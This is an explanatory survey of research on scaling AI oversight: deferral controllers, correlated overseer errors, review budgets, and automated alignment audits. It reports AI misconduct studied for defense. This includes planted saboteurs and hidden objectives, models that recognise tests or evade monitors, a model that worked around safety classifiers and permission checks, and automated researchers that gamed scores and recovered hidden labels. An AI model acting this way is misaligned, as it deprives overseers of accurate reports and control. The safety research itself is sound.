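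With a target of 5 percent and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful action. If more than one action in twenty is harmful, λ keeps rising and the system becomes more cautious.

Overman and Bayati prove that the harm rate over T actions is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ_safe is the value at which the fallback always wins. The excess over the target disappears as T grows, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

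The last step of the method is the hardest to carry out in a real laboratory, because someone has to find out whether each action was harmful. If that check misses half of the harmful actions, the true rate will be 10 percent when the controller holds the detected rate at 5 percent. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### From one overseer to ten

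They tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub. For each problem, an AI worker wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The most thorough patch had a 50 percent chance of coming from a worker with secret instructions to plant a security flaw suited to the code. The other two patches were always honest, and the one written with the least effort served as the fallback.

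The overseers were copies of a weaker model. Each saw the problem, the patch and four files chosen at random from the project, then rated how safe the patch looked. They didn't know what kinds of flaw to expect.

With GPT-5.4 as the worker, GPT-5.4-mini as the overseers and a 5 percent target, the share of problems on which the system accepted a sabotaged patch was:

| Overseers | Sabotaged patches accepted |
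| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 7 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 4.7% |

The second overseer lowered the rate by 0.7 points, while the last three together lowered it by 0.3. Even these gains may not come from better judgement. The controller pushes the rate toward 5 percent however many overseers there are, so any excess depends on how far λ had to rise first. With one overseer, an excess of 2.1 points over 300 problems means λ rose by at least 1.9. With ten overseers, the penalty sums ten differences instead of one, so a much smaller λ has the same effect.

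Counting one overseer's score ten times or using a larger step size would also have shortened the climb, without adding any information. Over 3,000 problems, the same climb would leave an excess of only about 0.2 points. In the long run, better overseers should mainly reduce how much good work the system rejects, but the comparison of one to ten overseers covers only sabotage.

### The cost in blocked work

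Overman and Bayati measured lost work in a separate run with Claude models and ten overseers.

| Policy | Sabotaged patches accepted | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Meeting the 5 percent target halved the number of solved problems. The system did only slightly better than one that always used the minimal patch and needed no overseers.

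Part of the loss would remain even with perfect overseers, because they would reject sabotaged patches that solve the problem. If sabotaged and honest patches solve problems equally often, and a perfect overseer replaces each sabotaged patch with the fallback, the system would solve about 20 percent of problems. By this rough estimate, 9 percentage points of the loss come from rejecting sabotaged patches and almost 6 from the overseers' mistakes.

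A simpler version of the experiment shows how much honest work can be lost. Five overseers with different specialties reviewed patches, and only 30 percent of problems included a sabotaged one. At the 5 percent target, the system blocked 79 percent of the sabotage attempts but deferred in 66.5 percent of problems. It therefore deferred in more than a third of all problems even though every patch in them was honest.

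The controller did clearly outperform voting when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati compared it with a majority vote whose threshold also adapted to meet the target. When the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 percent, the controller accepted sabotaged patches in 6.1 percent of cases, compared with 18.2 percent for the majority vote.

### How many votes a panel is worth

If five independent reviewers are each wrong 20 percent of the time, their majority vote is wrong 5.8 percent of the time. With nine reviewers, this falls to 2.0 percent.

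Copies of one model do worse because they share mistakes. The usual measure of this is the correlation between their errors, ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Averaging n independent scores divides their variance by n. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, averaging divides the variance by only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The *effective number* of overseers is the number of independent overseers that would be as useful as the n actual ones. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

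| Overseers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.4, a laboratory that goes from ten overseers to a hundred uses ten times as much compute but gains the equivalent of 0.3 of an overseer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent for a panel of independent judges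 of the same quality.

People often disagree about such questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Average correlation can also hide the most dangerous cases, in which every overseer is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems are a small sample, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. A laboratory therefore needs to measure joint failures directly, on tasks with known answers.

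### Varied models, prompts and evidence

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

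Shared mistakes also bias verdicts, because a judge tends to mark an answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71 percent of questions correctly and a larger Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions with known answers, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

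Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much a laboratory can gain from a more diverse pair of overseers. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, they both accept it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each overseer accepts 10 percent of false claims (p = 0.10). Two independent overseers would both accept 1 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 4.2 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 percent, but keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each overseer's error rate to 7 percent reduces it more, to 2.8 percent. More accurate overseers can be worth having even if they are less independent. With an error rate of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.5, both accept 2.6 percent.

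Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Their paper also describes how to find some shared mistakes without an answer key. For example, an examiner asks two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. In the paper's illustration, two models share mistakes on 10 of 100 such pairs, and contradictions reveal 6 of them. The other 4 stay hidden because the models are consistently wrong.

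Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and making the answers more random had almost no effect in Kohli's experiment, leaving the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94 votes and lowered accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. Reasoning helped the judges in *IF-RewardBench*, so its effect probably depends on the task.

Giving overseers different evidence may work better than giving them different instructions. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) compared ways of checking whether an AI had completed a task on a computer. Repeated checks helped most when the checker could use several tools to investigate. The paper suggests this is because each check could gather evidence in a different way.

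### Where to spend the next check

If extra overseers on one job add little, a laboratory can use them on other jobs. Suppose 20 of 100 jobs are bad and an overseer catches 80 percent of the bad jobs it sees. Checking every job once catches 16 bad jobs. Checking 20 randomly chosen jobs five times each uses the same compute but can catch only about four, because only about four of those 20 jobs are bad.

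Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, develops a theory of how to spread a limited review budget, concentrating it where it improves quality most. If σ (sigma) is the share of a type of task that an AI gets right without correction, the amount of supervised work of that type should be proportional to

σ√(σ(1 − σ))

Tasks get the most oversight when the AI's success rate, σ, is 75 percent. Reviewers rarely find anything to correct when the AI is nearly always right, and most of its work needs redoing when it is usually wrong. Tasks with a 95 percent success rate get 64 percent as much oversight as those at the peak, and tasks with a 25 percent success rate get a third as much. The exact peak depends on an assumption about how quickly the cost of oversight rises, and Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations.

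The theory also gives a minimum amount of review. If reviewers correct a fraction c of the errors they see, and the laboratory wants a share q of results to be right, it must review at least this share of the work:

(q − σ)/((1 − σ)c)

In Azevedo's example, the AI is right 55 percent of the time, reviewers correct 65 percent of the errors in the work they review, and the target accuracy is 80 percent. The laboratory has to review 85 percent of the work to reach that target. If reviewers could correct 90 percent of errors, reviewing 62 percent would be enough. If they corrected only half, reviewing everything would raise accuracy to only 77.5 percent.

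Good review can also make the worker look better than it is, which Azevedo calls *masking*. If a worker is right two thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70 percent of its errors, 90 percent of the final results will be right. A manager who looks only at those results might decide that the worker no longer needs review, but without review, accuracy would fall back to 67 percent. The laboratory should therefore record how often the worker was right before correction.

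*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that harder mathematics problems need more frequent checks of the reasoning. It also found that a system that generates more candidate solutions can usually check each one less often.

Azevedo's formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but a laboratory also has to consider how much harm each error would do. Suppose an ordinary job has a 15 percent chance of being bad and would do 1 unit of harm if it were, while a dangerous job has a 1 percent chance of being bad and would do 100. If an overseer catches 80 percent of bad jobs, one check prevents an average of 0.12 units of harm on the ordinary job and 0.8 on the dangerous one, so the laboratory should check the dangerous job first. A second, independent check of the dangerous job would prevent another 0.16 units, which is still more than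 a check of the ordinary job would prevent. But if half of the overseer's misses are mistakes that every copy makes, the second check prevents only 0.09, and the laboratory should check the ordinary job instead.

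## Automated audits that cover every copy of a model

Monitoring costs more as the amount of work grows, but a model audit, like Shulman's tests of saved emulations, costs the same however many copies the laboratory runs. If the audit costs A, the laboratory runs N copies, and monitoring costs m per copy, then oversight costs each copy

A/N + m

A $1 million audit costs $10 per copy if it covers 100,000 copies and $100,000 per copy if it covers ten, in addition to the cost of monitoring each copy. If monitoring costs $500 per copy, a laboratory with 100,000 copies could double its audit budget and raise the total cost of oversight by only about 2 percent.

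But a flaw that the audit misses is in every copy. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a flaw that would do $1,000 of damage per copy. With 100,000 copies, raising the audit's chance of catching the flaw by one percentage point prevents $50,000 of damage on average. With one copy, it prevents 50 cents. The risk is also all or nothing. A firm that hires 100,000 people from a population in which 5 percent are dishonest gets about 5,000 dishonest employees, and the rest can report them. A laboratory that runs 100,000 copies of one model will probably have no flawed copies, but there is a 5 percent chance that all of them are flawed.

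### Copies that differ from the audited model

The formula holds only if all the copies behave like the model the auditors examined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable blocks certain tasks in biology and hacking, while Mythos allows more of them for vetted customers. Instructions also affect how a copy behaves. On the company's website, safety instructions placed before the conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

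Later training can change a copy more deeply. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, cite experiments in which training a model on a narrow task made it misaligned in unrelated situations. A laboratory that retrains its workers for particular jobs therefore needs to audit each version. If there are V versions and each needs a supplementary audit costing B, the cost per copy is

(A + VB)/N + m

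If there are 50 versions and each supplementary audit costs $40,000, the $10 in the first example rises to $30, which is still cheap. But if every copy builds up its own memory and needs its own audit, V equals N, and supplementary audits become a per-copy cost, like monitoring.

### Finding a planted flaw

To measure how often auditors find flaws, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, made one using reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training:

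1. They wrote documents describing 52 biases in how reward models score answers, and trained a language model on them.
2. They trained it on example answers that exploited 47 of those biases.
3. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting the same 47.
4. They penalised it for admitting what it was doing.

The model also exploited the other five biases. It had apparently learned a general aim, to please reward models, rather than 47 separate habits. Three of four human teams uncovered this aim. The fourth team, which did not, could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

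People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025) had AI agents at Anthropic play it instead. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which look for recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. In one investigation, the agent used these tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

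A single investigation found the hidden aim 13 percent of the time. The agent often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When Bricken and colleagues ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

According to reading-group notes by Boyer (2025), each investigation takes three to eight hours, and the pooling agent starts with ten reports. If the investigations' chances of success were independent, at least one of the ten would find the aim 75 percent of the time. Bricken and colleagues measured 42 percent, about what four independent investigations would achieve. Some of the shortfall may arise because investigators follow the same wrong leads, and some because the pooling agent fails to recognise a correct report. Still, pooling roughly tripled the success rate and added little delay, since the investigations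 run in parallel.

These figures may be too optimistic, because Bricken and colleagues developed and tested the agent on the same flawed model. The agent also depended heavily on interpretability tools and on searching training data that described the flaw. The training data may not describe a flaw that arises by accident. In an open replication of the flawed model, Anthropic found that simple methods without access to the model's internals failed to uncover its aim.

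Bricken and colleagues built two other agents. One writes tests for a behavior that a researcher describes, and in 88 percent of its runs the test could tell a model with the behavior from one without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, without knowing what to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to review the conversations it selected. A reader's comment on the post notes that the agents missed a model that deliberately underperformed on research and another that wrote code to fit the tests. Those two flaws would matter more than most in an automated research pipeline.

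### Petri and the price of a conversation

In October 2025, Anthropic released *Petri*, a tool for running such conversations on any model. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools the target model calls, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic reports in its launch post that it tried 111 seeds on 14 models and observed deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

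Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seeds. To compare models, the company ran each seed with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model, and had three judges score every transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results don't depend on an AI company.

Published accounts usually give the size of an audit but not its price. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* explains what drives the cost. The auditor typically processes the most text because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and the default limit is 30 turns. A weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits, so the auditor is a poor place to save money. If each transcript cost $5, an audit with 2,100 transcripts would cost $10,500, or about 10 cents for each of 100,000 copies. An audit a hundred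 times larger would cost roughly the same as the $1 million in the first example.

### Better tools against more runs

The AuditBench experiments suggest that the way a laboratory expands an audit matters. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 flaws in models, including a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They used four training methods for each flaw, which produced 56 models. Half of the models learned their flaw from 40,000 documents about it, and half from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Before any training not to confess, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of attempts and those trained on conversations on about 9 percent. The stronger of two methods for training models not to confess lowered these rates to about 2 and 1 percent.

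In each run, an investigator agent wrote 25,000 tokens and then listed ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the average success rate over 16 runs on each model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Flaw found |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
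| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the target model out of its usual role. One has it continue raw text, another has it write the user's side of a conversation, and the third has it complete an answer that the auditor has begun. Without a helper model to supply many varied prompts, none of the three did better than ordinary chat. The auditing agent often used them badly or not at all.

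One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An auditing agent uncovered this by having the model write the user's side of conversations. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tried posing as one. It then identified the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. The agent rarely found the flaw through ordinary chat, and tools that examined the model's internals didn't help.

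For another flaw, a bias against AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. With a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, 14 of 16 runs succeeded. A laboratory without that tool would need about 32 independent runs to have the same chance of at least one success as a single run with it, and would still have to recognise which report was right. As with repeated votes, more runs reduce random failures but do little to expose a flaw that the available tools can't detect.

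On the hardest models, which had learned their flaw from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which training method produces flaws most like those of future models.

False leads also waste effort. Honesty steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a direction that researchers associate with honesty, often led target models to claim misalignment they didn't have. Even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses for someone to check. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none.

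### A blind test with healthy models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and also included two healthy versions without that training. They then ran a light version of the company's usual audit, with about 2,100 Petri transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

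The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97 percent confident about each saboteur. The other two also raised some suspicion. One had given a clearly false report when acting as a monitor, but the researcher found no other clear example and put the chance of sabotage below 50 percent. With only two healthy models, the test can't reliably estimate the false alarm rate. A false alarm can be expensive because withholding a model means none of its planned copies can run, although the laboratory can usually keep running the previous model.

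The automated auditor on its own found only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but the evidence was lost in the overall summary and averages. If 21 of 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and score 9 out of 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07, which is easy to miss when the healthy models also misbehave. Someone who opens the highest-scoring transcripts will find the sabotage quickly. A larger audit therefore needs a way to highlight its worst transcripts, because otherwise the extra conversations only dilute the evidence.

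The test was also easy. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and all of them sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. A model that only made its research slightly worse would leave no single incriminating transcript. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with what it could have achieved, and Treutlein and colleagues hadn't seen their automated auditors do this well.

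### Behavior too rare for an audit

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 in its automated audit, but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitored the model's actual work inside the company and found that it sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its tasks rather than pursue an aim of its own. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs.

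If a behavior appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, an audit of 2,100 conversations has a 19 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 conversations. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing situations that invite the behavior, but only if they think of those situations. At the same rate, 100,000 copies that each produce 1,000 outputs a day would show the behavior 10,000 times a day. Monitoring real work is therefore better suited to finding rare behavior, which is one reason a cheap audit can't replace it.

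*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) objects that Anthropic's auditors come largely from the same model family as the target, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. *Automated Behavioral Audit* (2026), a summary of the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, reports some evidence against outright favoritism. Anthropic used both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as investigators and judges, and the pattern of scores was consistent between them. But both are Claude models, so mistakes common to the family could remain.

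### Models that recognise tests

An audit is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real work. Many models can now tell when a conversation is a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

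Experiments with other models have had mixed results. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful requests, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The audit had therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* (2026) found that when audits became more realistic, concerning behavior rose slightly in two Claude models but fell slightly in GPT-5.5, perhaps because the realistic scenarios were also less harmful.

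Running more audit conversations can compensate for a model that recognises some tests, but not for one that recognises all of them. Suppose a flaw shows in 2 percent of conversations when the model believes they are real. One hundred test conversations then have an 87 percent chance of revealing it. If the model recognises a random half of them and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 63 percent, and another hundred conversations bring it back to 87 percent. If the model recognises every test the auditor can produce and behaves well in all of them, the chance is zero however many the laboratory runs.

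A laboratory usually doesn't know which case it faces. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and a 30 percent chance that a flawed model would recognise every test. After a very large number of clean results, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.9), or about 3.2 percent. A clean result from a test that the model is less likely to recognise can lower it further, but more tests of the same kind can't.

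Making tests more realistic also takes compute. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes a method in which the auditor drafts each message several times, using criticism from the target model, and sends the most realistic version. The researchers showed a model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was real. A perfectly realistic audit would be picked half the time. The method tripled the rate at which audits were picked for three of the four models tested, but the rate stayed below 50 percent. Each doubling of compute raised the rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Spending the compute on more branches of the conversation instead uncovered more concerning behavior. The researchers therefore prefer extra branches for current models, which don't appear to game tests very often, and realism for models that might.

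Some clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that better individual messages didn't make whole audits more convincing, because the scenarios were still harmful and the conversations still had an unnatural structure. Petri 2.0 reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent, partly by making opportunities for misbehavior less obvious. Some models then overlooked those opportunities, so their good behavior in those conversations was weak evidence of what they would do if they noticed one.

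Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the audit inside the software the model uses in real work, with its real instructions and tools. This removes some of the clues that the model is being tested and reduces the difference between the audited model and its working copies. Monitoring real work avoids artificial scenarios, but a model can evade monitors too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling the content of its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

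## Two Anthropic teams of automated researchers

Anthropic has used monitors, hidden tests and audits together on AI workers that do research. In April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to supervise a strong model's training with a weak model. In August, teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to remove ten kinds of misbehavior from small models. Both tasks are *outcome-gradable*, meaning an objective test can score the result. That makes them much easier to oversee than the fuzzy tasks discussed in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, but the workers still found many ways to game their scores.

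### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Weak-to-strong supervision* simulates this problem with two models. The weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels training examples, often incorrectly. The strong model is trained on those labels and ideally uses its existing knowledge to outperform the weak one.

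Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" and "teacher" are the two models' test scores, and the ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75. If the student scores the same as the teacher, the PGR is 0.

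Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine AI workers reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. Tokens and model training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The human effort may have cost nearly as much. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in the August study, their time would cost $16,800 before any compute. For similar money, the AI workers closed about four times as much of the gap. However, the two people were tuning existing methods, while the AI workers were free to invent new ones.

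### Remote scoring and a shared forum

Each AI worker had its own sandbox, an isolated workspace with tools for training and running models. Wen and colleagues removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test a method, a worker sent its predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues also kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that no worker could delete them by accident.

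The workers shared findings on a forum and uploaded their code for others to use. In development runs, sharing worked best when every sandbox held a full copy of the findings, because workers could then come across results they wouldn't have known to search for. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made the workers less effective. Without prescribed steps, they often tested an idea with a quick, small experiment before committing to a full training run.

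In the August study, a five-worker team closed 23.3 percent of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1 percent without it. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points, so the benefit of the forum is still uncertain.

### Why the copies converged on few ideas

When Wen and colleagues gave all nine workers the same open-ended instructions, the workers soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. This was probably because they had the same weights and background material, so they produced the same ideas first. A shared forum may add to this by drawing workers toward whatever scores well early.

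To measure the convergence, the researchers sorted the ideas into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of variety. For nine workers, the entropy is 3.2 bits if each works in a different family, about 1 bit if five work in one family and four in another, and zero if all work in the same family.

Giving each worker a different starting direction kept their approaches varied and led to faster progress and a better final score. The directions were deliberately vague. One worker might start with tools for examining the model's internals, and another with changing how much each training example counts. Listing specific ideas in advance worked much worse, because Claude's ideas again clustered around a few approaches and many that sounded good failed in practice. Even the team without directions reached almost triple the human baseline, according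 to Anthropic.

The August study found no such benefit. Workers did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. A separate experiment gave five workers five different human ideas. This raised the starting entropy from 1.5 to 1.9 bits, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better. Workers in these runs could all abandon their starting idea and see which methods were scoring best.

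Convergence may do less harm when the standard approach is already good. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98 percent of the August workers' methods used one published technique. When an AI judge rejected every proposal it didn't find surprising, the best sycophancy score rose from 23 to 34 percent of the gap, but the resulting model did worse in a separate audit. For power seeking, the same rule left the score unchanged and improved the audit result.

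### How the April workers gamed their scores

Some workers found shortcuts in the data. In a set of math problems, the most common answer was usually correct, so one worker ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a coding task, workers ran the programs to see whether they were correct, so they didn't need the teacher either. Others identified which AI model had written each program and learned which models were more reliable.

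Other tricks exploited the scoring server. Workers trained the same method many times with different random starting values, kept the version with the best score, and sometimes used it to train the next version. They also recovered a few hidden labels by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score changed.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the workers found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game.

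Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often a worker could ask for a score helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the workers rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A reader describes a similar failure in a comment on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact. The reader asked a Claude model for 20 submissions and told it that only a separate hidden test counted, but the last 13 were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds.

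Caps do so little partly because the amount by which luck inflates the best score grows slowly with the number of submissions. Suppose a worker submits equally good versions of a method, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 1,000 submissions will score about 3.2 points too high on average. A cap of 100 lowers this to 2.5 points, and a cap of ten lowers it to 1.5. Testing the winner once on fresh data removes the bias and lets honest workers keep the frequent feedback they need.

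### Failed transfer to a production model

The best method from the chat task had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding, where it relied on predictions the untrained student made poorly.

Wen and colleagues then tested one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, but here it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It used the strong model's preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. They tried only one method and one simple way of eliciting the preferences, so a better attempt might succeed.

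No monitor would have prevented this failure, because the method involved no cheating. It depended on features of the small models and their data that the production model lacked. A laboratory therefore needs to use some of its checking budget to repeat results in the setting where it plans to apply them.

### The checks in the August study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave the workers a different kind of task. Each team had to train one kind of misbehavior out of an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four other AI agents first surveyed earlier research for the five workers. The workers then proposed methods, trained the model with each one for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the scores to choose what to try next. A run ended after 48 hours or when progress stopped.

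Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind of misbehavior. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress and gives a method zero if it makes no progress on one benchmark. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third scores 40 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 57 percent.

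Each method went through these checks:

1. Frozen paper. Before training, the worker writes a short paper that describes the method, the data and the reasons it might work. The system locks the paper before any results come in, so the worker can't change its explanation to suit them.
2. Code monitor. A copy of Opus 4.8 reads the actual code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, training answers from the worker itself or another frontier model, or data from a larger model.
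3. Comparison of code and paper. Another monitor rejects the method if the code does something materially different from the paper, or if the paper omits a detail needed to reproduce it. Any later change to the code requires new approval.
4. Isolated evaluator. The worker hands over a trained model, and a separate program tests it and returns only summary scores. The operating system blocks the worker from reading the hidden test data. The evaluator also disqualifies models that have become clearly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.
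5. Hidden tests. After the search, the researchers test the leading methods on a benchmark that the workers never knew about. They also try the chosen method on a larger model and run Petri audits.
6. Transcript audit. Claude Sonnet 5 reads the record of every worker's session, including its written reasoning, and rates each part for suspicion. Opus 4.8 then reviews every flagged session in full.

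The August workers submit a model to the evaluator and never see the test questions, so they can't recover the labels as the April workers did. Using several benchmarks matters too. In a run with only one benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2 percent and −12 percent, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

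### Progress on ten kinds of misbehavior

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
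| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately | 57% |
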